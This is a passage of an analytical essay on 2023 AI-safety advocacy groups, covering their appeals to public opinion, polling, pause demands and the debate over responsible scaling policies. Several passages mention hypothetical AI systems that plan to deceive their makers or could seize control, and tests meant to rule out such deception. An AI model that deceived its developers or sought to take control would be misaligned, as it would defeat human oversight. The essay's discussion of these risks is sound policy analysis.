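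The Center also told lawmakers openly that the risk of extinction was the reason for its proposals, which would have been an odd way to begin a meeting in Congress a year earlier. By October, however, the Center was describing its approach more cautiously, in a passage that no longer used the word "extinction". It said that it discussed "a diverse range of AI risks" with policymakers and was upfront about its focus on catastrophic ones.

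To draft a law, the Center had to define an advanced AI system, and readers of its autumn post on LessWrong criticized the definition. The law would cover any model that met any of several criteria, including a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and training on more than a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. One critic replied that nearly every language model of the previous six months had trained on at least that much text, which contradicted the Center's claim that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. The Center answered that if the feedback showed this claim was wrong, it would rethink the proposals or drop the claim.

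The Center also defended its low threshold. It wrote that existing models probably could not cause a catastrophe, but that the authority needed legal power over any model that might. Llama 2, the best open model, scored 68.9% on the exam, and the Center set the limit just above that score because regulating weaker models seemed pointless when anybody could already download Llama 2.

A more sympathetic commenter thought the Center should admit that the law would eventually affect most people working on generative AI. Suppose a training run of 10^27 operations is dangerous with today's methods, and methods become twice as efficient every year. After ten years they will be about a thousand times as efficient (2^10 = 1,024), so 10^24 operations will achieve the same result. To stay safe for a decade, a fixed limit would have to start about a thousand times below today's dangerous level. The commenter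 suggested starting higher and halving the limit each year.

This seems right, and it shows a drawback of acting while lawmakers are receptive. A group that promises legislative text immediately has to choose numbers before anybody knows the correct ones, which gives opponents something specific to attack. But if the group waits for better numbers, Congress may have lost interest by then. No such law passed, and the Center has since closed.

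### Holly Elmore and the outside game

Holly Elmore made the opportunity argument most fully in September 2023, in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum's week-long debate about pausing AI. She had worked in animal advocacy, and did not work on AI safety until campaigning for a pause became an option. Her essay became the case for PauseAI US, the group she organised.

Her central claim was that AI risk had entered the *Overton window*, the range of ideas people can propose in public without seeming extreme. She wrote that people had stopped dismissing the subject as science fiction since ChatGPT's release. She quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg's remark that the window was moving so fast it was "breaking the sound barrier". As evidence, she cited AIPI's poll from about a month earlier and surveys showing majority support for a pause.

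Elmore took her essay's central contrast, between the *inside game* and the *outside game*, from the animal movement. The inside game means working within the institutions one wants to change. In AI safety, that meant taking a job at an AI company, advising officials or quietly working towards an influential post. The outside game means putting pressure on institutions through protests, open letters and public campaigns.

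Elmore thought cooperating with companies and putting public pressure on them worked best together. In the animal movement, the Good Food Institute could celebrate Tyson Foods' investment in a clean-meat company while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media. More radical activists broke into factory farms at night and filmed the conditions. She argued that companies make voluntary promises more readily when the alternative is worse for them. An AI company that feared public anger might likewise welcome outside safety testers, who in 2023 had to worry about losing access to its models.

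AI safety had almost no outside game, which Elmore attributed largely to history. While the public thought the subject was absurd, only inside work could succeed, so the field attracted people suited to it, and they kept their habits after conditions changed. Her argument therefore relies unusually heavily on the public having become receptive. She told insiders that their strategy had been reasonable until about 2022 but had since lost its main justification.

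She expected public support to help even without a formal pause. American law requires agencies to assess the environmental effects of certain projects before construction, and she cited an estimate that a federal assessment takes 3.4 years on average. Some experts were talking about extinction risk from AI within five years, so she wrote that a few years of bureaucratic delay would be "a godsend".

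Elmore also gave reasons to hurry besides the danger itself. People would come to depend on advanced AI and enjoy using it, which would make them less willing to stop. AI companies might become entangled in their own regulation. The issue might also become partisan, which she considered the biggest risk of campaigning. Her nightmare was that Donald Trump would announce he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents would then start to favour faster development. She argued that AI would become political whether or not campaigners got involved, so they should build a coalition too varied for either party to claim.

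### Four kinds of receptiveness

Colson, Larsen and Elmore all believed that people had become willing to listen, but they had different people in mind. "Receptiveness" can mean at least four things, each of which can change without the others.

Public opinion favoured caution about AI in 2023, but it had done so before. AI Impacts lists a 2022 survey by MITRE and Harris in which 82% of respondents wanted AI regulated.

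*Salience*, or how much the issue mattered to voters, was very low. In Gallup's regular poll on the country's most important problem, fewer than 1% of Americans named AI. The Pew Research Center (2023) found that the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% the following summer, but greater awareness did not necessarily mean that people would vote on the issue.

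Lawmakers can pay more attention to an issue while it remains a low priority for voters. Members of Congress follow the news, meet company leaders and look for new issues to lead on, and several had AI proposals by the time AIPI launched. The Center for AI Policy needed lawmakers' interest most, because a small team with a draft bill doesn't need millions of worried voters if enough legislators are curious and nobody powerful objects.

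The end of a taboo among experts may have been the largest change of the year, though it is the hardest to measure. The extinction statement in May had made the subject respectable enough to raise with a senator. Elmore wrote about another taboo, inside the AI safety community. Since April, colleagues had repeatedly told her that public campaigning would embarrass everyone working on the problem and that companies would stop cooperating. She replied that the idea was now too widely discussed for one group's behaviour to discredit it.

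The two best-supported changes, in lawmakers' attention and in what experts would say publicly, both concern fairly small groups. AIPI's case for launching depended more on a change among the general public, for which the evidence was weaker.

### Polls, wording and sponsors

The polling evidence was easy to criticize because the results depended heavily on the question asked. The figures below come from the AI Impacts review, except for the row on the AIMS survey, which comes from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

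| Survey, 2023 | What respondents chose between | For caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI/YouGov | Going "slowly and deliberately" or speeding up, after brief arguments | 82% | 8% |
| AIPI/YouGov | Slowing AI down or developing it more quickly | 72% | 12% |
| AIPI/YouGov | Whether stopping or greatly slowing progress would be good | 62% | 26% |
| YouGov | A six-month pause on some kinds of development | 58% | 23% |
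| Rethink Priorities | A pause on AI research, after arguments from both sides | 51% | 25% |
| AIPI/YouGov | A legally enforced pause on advanced research | 49% | 25% |
| AIMS | Too fast, too slow, or fine as it is (30%) | 49% | 2.5% |
| Public First | Slower, faster, or about the same pace (39%) | 33% | 11% |

Much of the range from 33% to 82% came from the wording of the questions. Sampling error of about three points cannot explain it. Most people would like anything dangerous done "slowly and deliberately", and few would choose the opposite. When Public First offered the current pace as an option, it was the most popular answer. Support among AIPI's own respondents fell as the proposal became more concrete. The 49% who supported an enforced pause are a better guide to support for PauseAI's demand than the 72% in the headline.

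The 76% who saw a possible threat to human existence also need careful reading. AIPI asked whether AI "could eventually" pose one, so someone who puts the chance at 1% over several centuries could agree. AI Impacts noted that the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% in one survey and 15% in another, depending on the framing. Between 6% and 22% of respondents in three surveys said AI was already smarter than people. Many respondents probably had no settled view and formed one on the spot. Still, some campaigners considered even a small chance enough reason for a halt, so a voter who thought extinction merely possible was a potential ally.

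The complaint about sponsors is weaker. AI Impacts warned that AIPI campaigns for caution and that Public First, Rethink Priorities and Data for Progress may have had agendas too. But a majority supported a six-month pause when YouGov asked its own question about one, and in an Ipsos survey 75% thought unchecked development was the bigger risk, while 21% thought it was regulation slowing AI down. None of the surveys in the review found more people wanting to speed up AI than to slow it down. The surveys suggest that very few Americans wanted faster AI, and that somewhere between a third and four-fifths wanted it slower.

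The low priority people gave to AI risk was a more serious problem for the campaigners. In polls that compared AI with other threats, people worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Their worries about AI were mainly about misinformation, lost jobs and surveillance, and less often about losing control of it. Organised interests tend to get their way on issues that voters ignore, and the AI industry was the best-organised interest on this one.

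AIPI answered that the issue would become salient as AI's impact grew. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, published in June 2026, Elmore recalled asking AI safety experts in Berkeley about a pause because the idea had polled so well after the pause letter. They told her that the public might agree but that the issue wasn't salient, and that extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement. She thinks they mistook the politics of the moment for a permanent fact, as many people once did with gay marriage. The comparison shows that opinion can shift quickly, though for every cause that won this way, there are others that never gained wide support.

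### The charge that a pause is bad politics

Some people who shared the campaigners' fears agreed that the public was listening but thought the campaigners were wasting the opportunity on the wrong demand. In October 2023, one forum writer compared them with English campaigners who stop houses from being built by asking for homes that are affordable and do little harm to the countryside. Those campaigners never call for a halt to housebuilding, but their conditions are often so demanding that nobody builds. The writer suggested that AI campaigners likewise demand audits, ethics reviews and proof of safety, which sound reasonable and might still stop the most dangerous models.

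Commenters cited opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops as counterexamples, since they had said plainly what they were against. One commenter doubted that housing was a useful comparison, because builders are much weaker than AI companies and no country fears losing a housebuilding race. Another cited survey figures in which 70% wanted AI regulated roughly as the United States regulates medicines, compared with 51% for a pause. The milder demand was more popular, but by less than the housing comparison would suggest.

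Elmore defended the word "pause" as short and hard to distort. She argued that campaigners have little control over the law that results from their efforts, so their message should "fail safe", meaning that even a crude version should do no harm. "Regulate AI" can mean almost anything, including rules that suit the companies.

Leicht disputed this point in *Press Play To Continue* in 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht argues that a crude pause is the most dangerous kind. If only the United States stops, the chips, money and talent will gather in another country, perhaps one where voters have no say. A safe pause would need an enforceable treaty, which is slow, and politicians facing an election will take the quick domestic win and put off the treaty.

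Leicht also doubted that a radical demand helps moderate ones, because that effect requires moderates who share the radicals' aims but prefer softer means. The Democratic moderates Mark Warner and John Fetterman instead rejected the whole premise within hours, using phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First". The bill's sympathisers came from the populist ends of both parties, whose ideas seldom win 60 votes in the Senate. Leicht preferred to start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditing, and legislate further once auditors had found specific failures.

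Leicht has the stronger argument about the treaty. Elmore defined a pause as global, but the first serious bill in Congress was national, with limits on chip exports instead of an international agreement. This was the crude version of a pause, without the part that was supposed to make it safe. Leicht's claim about moderates looks weaker. It was based on the first week's reactions, and in October *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that leaders of the companies building frontier AI were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Nobody can show that campaigners caused this, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that calls for a pause had only driven respectable people away.

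### Opinion and salience in 2026

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. Around eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

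The nearest comparison from 2023 is the AIMS survey, in which 49% said "too fast", 15 points lower than in 2026. But 19% of AIMS respondents were uncertain, while almost nobody in the 2026 results falls outside the three main answers. Among AIMS respondents who gave an opinion, about 60% said "too fast", so the real change may be closer to five points. The two surveys used different samples and wording, so even that figure is rough. Still, it suggests that AIPI was right about public opinion in 2023 and that three years of rapid progress in AI have moved opinion only a little further.

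AI has become more important to voters, but it remains a low priority. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI as the country's biggest issue and 4% placed it first or second, compared with 46% who placed the cost of living first or second. In July, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked voters which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, and AI was not among the answers that at least 4% gave. In October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as leading priorities, but not AI.

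Elmore is more optimistic. She wrote in June that Americans now rank AI danger as more important than abortion or guns. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported similar results from Blue Rose's polling, with climate change added to the list. In Echelon's polling, AI ranked above abortion, but only because abortion had fallen to 2%, and it ranked below climate and the environment, which stood at 6%.

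In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections, and only 6% included AI or data centres. Lawmakers have nonetheless gone well beyond the curiosity they showed in 2023, as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill shows. Elmore also quoted Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, calling extinction risk from AI the country's "highest and most urgent national priority". Politicians' interest in AI has grown more than its importance to voters, which fits the Center for AI Policy's theory better than AIPI's.

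The bipartisan agreement that Colson celebrated has weakened. Among Democrats, 76% now think AI is developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans consider the risks very serious. Elmore had feared that Trump would adopt the pause and turn his opponents against it. Trump has instead resisted slowing down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Yet most Republicans still find the pace too fast, and neither party has made the issue its own. Of the twelve policy areas Daniller and colleagues asked about, AI had the largest share of adults agreeing with neither party, at 51%, followed by the budget deficit at 33%.

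It is still unclear what might make voters act on what they already believe. In a later survey, The Argument, an American magazine, found that a quarter of voters thought AI could lead to human extinction but did not rank it as an important issue. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. AIPI had given nearly the same explanation in 2023. Yank-Jacobs worried that what finally changes this will be a crisis.

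## Technical research and company promises could not be relied on: the Campaign for AI Safety and ControlAI

On 1 April 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on the forum LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. Yudkowsky was a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research bodies. He thought survival was unattainable and suggested that people help humanity die with a little more dignity. The post appeared on April Fools' Day, which left some doubt about whether he was serious, but a colleague explained, with his approval, that only the title and one of the answers were jokes.

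Yudkowsky described a failure he expected, in which somebody at an AI company finds signs that a new system may be planning to deceive its makers. The managers ask what they can do, and nobody knows, because spotting the danger doesn't tell anyone how to build a system without it. The project continues because the evidence is uncertain and rivals are close behind. This scenario combines two complaints, that the science is weak and that companies would ignore a warning even if the science produced one. The groups founded in 2023 made both complaints, often without distinguishing between them.

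At that time he saw no political way out either. If DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he wrote, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. But in *Time* on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres. His view of the science had hardly changed. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, with no second attempt if the first one killed everybody. But other people's reactions had given him "a tiny flash of hope". Friends had told him that outsiders hearing about the danger for the first time tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. Two days after the article appeared, though, he added that he didn't expect governments to adopt his proposal.

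Conjecture, the company ControlAI later grew out of, had published a similar warning in February. *AGI in sight* (Conjecture, 2023) described an "end-game for AGI" that humans were losing. Conjecture saw a significant chance of AGI within five years, and could think of no obstacle that would delay companies by more than six months once they tried to remove it. Its evidence about safety came from models already in use. Nobody could stop language models from making things up or explain how a large model reached its decisions, and nobody had predicted GPT-3's abilities, which people discovered by playing with it. Conjecture doubted that anyone would solve alignment soon, but it was still researching narrower problems, such as keeping an AI system within set bounds.

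An outsider could check some of this evidence by chatting with a language model for ten minutes, which made the pessimism easy to borrow.

### Nik Samoylov's two explanations

Samoylov openly borrowed Yudkowsky's argument. *Campaign for AI Safety*, his appeal for volunteers, began by saying that he generally agreed with Yudkowsky's position. The appeal mentioned the laughter that Yudkowsky's argument had caused at a White House press conference, and a comment dated 1 April linked to it, so Samoylov probably wrote it within three days of the *Time* article. The comment was posted under *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay that counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team in a company of about 400. The essay found very little research with a plan for solving the core difficulties in under five years.

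In the appeal, Samoylov said that public understanding was missing. "Democracy does not work in darkness," he wrote, and he was encouraged that few people now laugh at nuclear weapons. He asked for help from people in advertising, politics and law. He said that laws and treaties would give people time to do alignment research.

He gave his other reason only when commenters questioned him. He firmly believed that nobody would solve alignment any time soon, and he added that only the force of law could stop new capabilities. Without this comment, it would be unclear why he wanted a halt, since better public understanding could just as well have led to more money for research. One commenter had asked how a government that paid for alignment research would avoid funding people who merely relabeled their usual work as alignment.

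It is hard to say how firmly Samoylov held this opinion. He also wrote that until a couple of weeks earlier he had "lived happily believing AGI was just nonsense", having seen one gimmick after another. GPT-4 had come out about two weeks before, although he didn't name it. He had never had any hopes for alignment research to lose. He had adopted the judgement of one of the field's most pessimistic experts, with very little time to compare it with the views of others.

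One commenter warned Samoylov that people who have just realised how important AI is feel that they must act at once. Another blamed OpenAI's existence on Elon Musk's determination to act before talking to anyone, though a third pointed out that Musk and others had discussed the idea at length beforehand. Samoylov promised to consult people, but his website was already running.

Around the start of June, Samoylov reported in a Campaign for AI Safety update that Rishi Sunak had promised to look into existential risk from AI, and urged his readers to "go all the way to a moratorium". Most of the update concerned persuasion. The Campaign had tested alternatives to the phrase "godlike AI" and found that "killer AI" and "uncontrollable AI" worried people more but won less agreement. It had also put up new billboards in San Francisco and appointed judges for its treaty competition. Samoylov did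 not mention the state of alignment research. Pessimism about technical research may have led him to demand a moratorium, but his work was the kind a market researcher could do to improve public understanding.

### ControlAI and responsible scaling

ControlAI says it formed in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, because the major AI companies had "coalesced around" responsible scaling policies. These were promises about scaling, which means building ever larger and more autonomous AI systems. "Responsible capabilities scaling" was on the summit's list of topics, and ControlAI wanted to keep governments from endorsing it.

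Under such a policy, a company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If the tests find none, it carries on. If they find one, the company is supposed to have matching safeguards in place before it releases the model or trains a stronger one. Anthropic published the first such policy from a major company. The policy sorted AI systems into safety levels, but Anthropic had not yet worked out what safeguards the fourth level, ASL-4, would need. Miotti and Wasil described that level as AGI-like.

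They objected that scaling policies reversed the burden of proof. In other high-risk industries, a company has to show that its plans are safe, but under a scaling policy it could continue until somebody showed that a model was dangerous. With a risk of extinction, that might be too late. They also objected that each company wrote its own rules and judged its own compliance. A company could even abandon its policy if it decided a competitor posed an unacceptable risk, and companies in a race would easily find such competitors. They also worried that the tests would be incomplete, because a complete set would require a complete list of dangerous abilities, and people kept finding new abilities long after a model's release.

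They also objected that "the safeguards do not exist." Nobody knew how to control AGI, they argued, so a company that promised the right safeguards was promising something nobody had invented, and if a test did reveal a dangerous model, there was no countermeasure. ControlAI therefore saw the policies as permission to keep scaling under a reassuring name. Max Tegmark likened the name to "clean coal".

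Yet Miotti and Wasil's alternative also depended on research, which ControlAI evidently thought might work if nobody was racing. They proposed a global cap on training at 10^24 operations, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. Only a new international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, could exceed it. The consortium would recruit scientists from all member countries to study how to control powerful AI, and would build stronger systems once it had convincing evidence that it could do so safely.

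ControlAI counts it as an achievement that the summit's communique endorsed neither scaling nor scaling policies, and says that Sunak refused to use the term even when asked directly. These are the group's own claims, and they don't show how much was due to ControlAI rather than other critics. The result was also modest by the standard Miotti and Wasil had set before the summit. They would have called it "adequate" only if the attendees agreed in principle that governments must limit scaling, and ControlAI doesn't claim that they did.

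### Evan Hubinger's defence

The best contemporary defence of scaling policies came from Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft the company's policy and had earlier spent three years at MIRI. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, posted on 14 October, Hubinger (2023) welcomed the pause campaigns but thought they lacked a coherent policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what should end it, and should try to get that condition written into scaling policies. Anyone with no such condition, he argued, wants a permanent stop, which he sympathised with but did not yet think realistic.

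Under Hubinger's plan, companies would first promise to stop scaling when their models reached certain abilities and to resume only when they met safety targets. For weak models, tests of ability would be nearly sufficient, since a model that couldn't seize control if it tried is safe in that respect, whatever its goals. Stronger models would also need a test of what they would try to do, and Hubinger admitted that nobody yet had a reliable one. He wanted the policies to say openly that this test was still unspecified. Governments would then turn the promises into law. Researchers might later learn to read a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception, and the law would require companies to pass that test. Until such a test existed, the law would block companies from scaling further, and they would have to shift resources to research.

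Hubinger's argument was partly tactical. He thought it best to get companies to sign before the limits reduced their profits, because companies give up future profits more readily than present ones. He also thought governments could deal well with a reckless 20% of an industry once the other 80% had committed to a standard.

Hubinger and ControlAI agreed that nobody had safeguards for the most dangerous systems. They disagreed about what a company would do when it reached the point where its policy specified none. Hubinger answered that the law would stop it by then, so his plan depends on how likely such a law is. His complaint about vagueness was fair for some campaigners, but the Center for AI Policy already had a bill, and ControlAI named a number and an institution 17 days after he posted. He was more convincing on the burden of proof, because his version of a scaling policy required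 the company to demonstrate safety for models that might be able to take over. Miotti and Wasil said scaling policies failed to require this.

In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a discussion among people who worked on AI safety, one participant called Anthropic's policy an "IOU on the most important questions". At the start of 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's post found that Anthropic still had not added its requirements for ASL-4, about a year and a half after publishing the policy. The reviewer saw no likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies if AGI came soon, and doubted that American law would make them. The reviewer thought that scaling policies imposed by regulation might still be "pauses done right", but that voluntary ones were not. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan.

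Hubinger later wrote that Anthropic had clearly specified its ASL-4 thresholds, one for weapons of mass destruction and one for automated AI research. The company tested Claude Opus 4 against both before releasing it in 2025 and found that it reached neither. The thresholds define when the fourth level begins, but not what a company must do once a model gets there, which is what ControlAI had asked. By October 2026, company leaders were calling for a slowdown, which comes close to admitting that their own frameworks would not slow them down enough.

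### Four complaints that sound alike

The most common argument in 2023 that safety research wasn't working was that it was too slow. In *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, Larsen (2023) supported this with figures, citing a sketch in which Chris Olah of Anthropic put the chance that AI safety was harder than the Apollo programme at about 40%. Apollo had taken around a million person-years. Fewer than a thousand people worked on AI safety, so the same amount of work would take them more than a thousand years. The comparison is crude because a field can grow quickly, as Apollo did, but Larsen's argument required only a significant chance that alignment was hard. He also expected the computing power needed for dangerous AI to fall by a factor of 2.5 every year and the computing power available to companies to grow fourfold, so the gap between them would shrink tenfold each year.

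None of the founders argued outright in 2023 for the much stronger claim that alignment may be impossible. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves. Conjecture thought that training on human feedback could never solve alignment, but that claim concerns only one method. Meindertsma came closest a year later, when he admitted he didn't know whether anyone could build provably safe AI. If alignment were impossible, the logical demand would be a permanent ban, but most of the groups asked for temporary measures.

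The third complaint is that companies would not use what research finds. Yudkowsky gives the example of managers who carry on despite a warning, and Miotti and Wasil make a similar point about the exception for competitors. This complaint would still apply after a breakthrough in alignment, because a company that knew how to make its system safe might skip the work if a rival were a month ahead.

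In October 2023, Connor Leahy of Conjecture and Gabriel Alfour made a harsher criticism in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards AGI should stop, but publicly supported scaling policies because these seemed more achievable. They called this lying and said it let companies present a moratorium as an extreme position. They also pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had ties to the AI safety community. They singled out Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher whose writings Conjecture had recommended eight months earlier, and said companies were using his policies to "safety-wash scaling".

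| Complaint | Who made it | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Research is too slow | Yudkowsky, Conjecture, Samoylov, Larsen | More time, through a pause or slower development |
| Alignment may be impossible | Nobody outright; Meindertsma left it open | A permanent ban |
| Companies won't use the results | Yudkowsky, Miotti and Wasil | Binding rules and outside enforcement |
| Companies have captured safety researchers | Leahy and Alfour | Researchers stating their views openly, and advice from people independent of the companies |

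The charge of capture has the least evidence. One commenter replied that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 without being dishonest. Another asked whether most people at the companies and their funders believed that AGI progress should stop. If they didn't, Leahy and Alfour were treating ordinary disagreement as concealment. Leahy and Alfour also offered silence as evidence of a hidden belief, which makes their argument difficult to refute.

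A third commenter didn't fully share their view but explained why it was tempting. When a senator asked Sam Altman in May 2023 about his old remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, Altman talked about jobs. When pressed, he said he feared "significant harm to the world". According to the commenter, Dario Amodei left his own 10–25% estimate out of his Senate testimony. Amazon had also promised Anthropic $4 billion, which gave the company a strong incentive to decide that its models had not reached the next danger level.

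These examples are about chief executives, though, and salaried safety researchers are in a different position. People who need access to a company probably soften what they say about it, and Elmore's colleagues had worried that public campaigning would lose them the companies' cooperation. But this is far from showing that they are a community of liars. Leahy also had an interest in the matter. Staff at his company, Conjecture, had acknowledged in February that people could see it as a competitor of the AI companies they were criticising.

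### Pessimists and the disillusioned

Most of the founders who thought alignment research was failing, including Samoylov and Meindertsma, had never done any. Thomas Larsen, who had studied machine learning in Michigan, was an exception. According to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, he took part in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, in the summer of 2022 and the winter of 2023. He continued his research at MIRI before leaving to found the Center for AI Policy. He also did contract work for OpenAI, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Thomas Larsen*. The notes to a 2023 interview on the *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show* date his move into policy to earlier that year.

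Larsen had already changed his mind about technical research before he changed jobs. On 5 November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, he published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* with Olivia Jimenez and Akash Wasil (Akash, 2022). They wrote that a few months earlier they had urged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. They now thought about half of alignment researchers should work on delaying AGI instead. Miotti, who commented on a draft of the post, later wrote ControlAI's policy paper with Wasil.

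They did think research was going badly. They expected AGI in five to fifteen years and considered the current approaches unlikely to work. But they also argued that effort counted most in buying time, because many people could do useful work on it, whereas only a few exceptional people make real progress on alignment. They added that delaying AGI by a year would give every alignment researcher an extra year.

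One commenter replied with a quick estimate that there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI. If a person working to slow AI down cancels out one of those 30,000, a year of this work delays AI by a thirty-thousandth of a year, or about 17.5 minutes. Across all 300 researchers, that adds 3.65 days of research. The same person could have spent the whole year on research, so on this estimate buying time is a hundred times less effective. The estimate assumes that each person has only average influence. Anyone who could change a decision at a leading company or help pass a law binding all 30,000 would do far better.

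In 2022 Larsen and his co-authors focused on the companies. They wanted to persuade AI researchers of the danger and develop tests that would reveal it, and they admitted that they had thought little about governments. John Wentworth, Larsen's former mentor at MATS, told him that spreading general concern was a poor use of effort and advised him to identify the people who make the decisions. For regulation, this meant finding the congressional staff who would write a law and the swing votes needed to pass it, rather than building a giant political movement. The Center for AI Policy later worked in much this way, although Larsen's launch post does not mention the conversation.

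Larsen's September 2023 essay is the nearest thing from that year to a public explanation of the move, though it argues for policy and doesn't describe his career. He wrote that developers were "not on track to align AI before it becomes catastrophically dangerous", so governments needed the power to stop them. He objected that the hope of building aligned AIs to defend everyone against dangerous ones assumed someone could align the defenders. He put the chance of AI capable of causing a catastrophe by 2030 at more than 20%, which he said added urgency. A paper about testing models for extreme risks recommended delaying or pausing a training run after sufficiently worrying results. Larsen commented that he was disappointed it did not say "cancel", since most people who worked on the paper agreed that nobody could yet align a superintelligence.

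Larsen had left technical research and thought its current methods would probably fail, which partly supports calling him disillusioned. But the international agency he proposed in the same essay would have had a side devoted to solving safety, running several lines of research in parallel because any of them might fail. Later, he directed $40,000 from a grant-making budget to an alignment researcher whose project he thought would probably fail, because he considered it cheap, neglected, and important if it worked. People who have given up on a field don't usually fund projects in it that they expect to fail. Larsen seems to have concluded that the research needed more time than it was going to get, and that he could do more to provide that time than to speed up the research.

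MIRI is a clearer case of disillusionment. It began a new research push in 2017. By MIRI's later account, its head, Nate Soares, wrote in December 2020 that the push had "largely failed". By 2022 neither he nor Yudkowsky knew of a new direction promising enough to work on themselves. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. The institute would keep funding some alignment work, but had become more doubtful that such work would produce results in time unless policy gave the field longer.

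About three years passed between Soares's admission and that announcement, with Yudkowsky's advice about dying with dignity coming in the middle. During that time, MIRI's leaders lost faith in their research but did not turn the institute towards governments. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* gave a second reason for the new strategy besides pessimism: the institute had become relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

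## Which reason each case depends on

Like MIRI, most of the writers behind the 2023 campaigns gave more than one reason, so listing them all would not be very useful. A reason is a main one if the writer's case for their own kind of policy work would fail without it.

The table shows the results of this test for eight texts from 2023, in rough order of date. Five came from groups at or near their launch. The other three are by Colbourn, who did not found a group; by Barten and Meindertsma, who wrote when PauseAI was a few months old; and by Elmore, whose essay later became the case for PauseAI US.

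| Text | Short timelines | Public receptiveness | Technical pessimism | Another reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Campaign for AI Safety*, with Samoylov's comment | Absent | Absent: "What is missing is public understanding" | Main: "not going to be solved any time soon" | Duty to inform: "People must know the dangers" |
| Colbourn's appeal | Main: "a matter of months" | Supporting: "Let's build on this momentum" | Main: "now years behind where it needs to be" | Consent: "distinct lack of democratic mandate" |
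| PauseAI, Brussels release | Supporting: "rapidly approaching" | Supporting: "more than 60% of the public in favor" | Supporting: "work on the AI alignment problem" | Distrust of companies: "locked in a race to the bottom" |
| Barten and Meindertsma | Supporting: "close to human level already" | Supporting: "could rapidly gain support" | Main: "We lack the technical solutions" | Consent: "the wishes of a handful of CEOs" |
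| AIPI, launch release | Absent | Main: "strong majority of voters" | Absent | Gap in the field: "The AI space lacks an organization" |
| Center for AI Policy, launch post | Absent | Main: "harness the current energy" | Supporting: "for multiple years" | Gap in the field: "conducting advocacy now" |
| Elmore's essay | Supporting: "timelines are likely too short" | Main: "We can now talk to the public" | Supporting: "we aren't on track to fix the problem" | Gap in the field: "large and neglected opportunity" |
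| Miotti and Wasil | Main: "within the next 2-5 years" | Supporting: "the public is calling for regulation" | Main: "The safeguards do not exist" | Distrust of companies: "rely on companies to govern themselves" |

The argument in PauseAI's press release depends on the claim that companies in a race will not stop by themselves. None of the three reasons is its main one. The argument would still work without the survey or the surprising speed of progress. It would also still work if there were good news about alignment, which was only one of the things the group wanted a pause for.

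### The close calls

Colbourn gave all three reasons at length, but his case depends mainly on AGI being near and alignment research not being ready. If the research had been ready, he would not have needed a moratorium, however soon AGI came. If AGI had been thirty years away, a field that was "years behind" might have caught up. He welcomed the growth in public awareness, and it made him more hopeful, but he would hardly have given up if people had been indifferent. He called his demands "big asks" and suggested everything from ballot initiatives to memes.

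AIPI gave no date for AGI. Colson expected AI to become "increasingly pervasive" in the coming years, but that is a forecast about how widely people will use it. AIPI also warned that the next phases of development could bring catastrophe, but didn't say when, so somebody who expected AGI in 2060 could have agreed with the whole release. Colson came closest to technical pessimism when he said that nobody yet understood how the latest systems worked. That is a reason for caution, but he didn't predict that research would fail or come too late.

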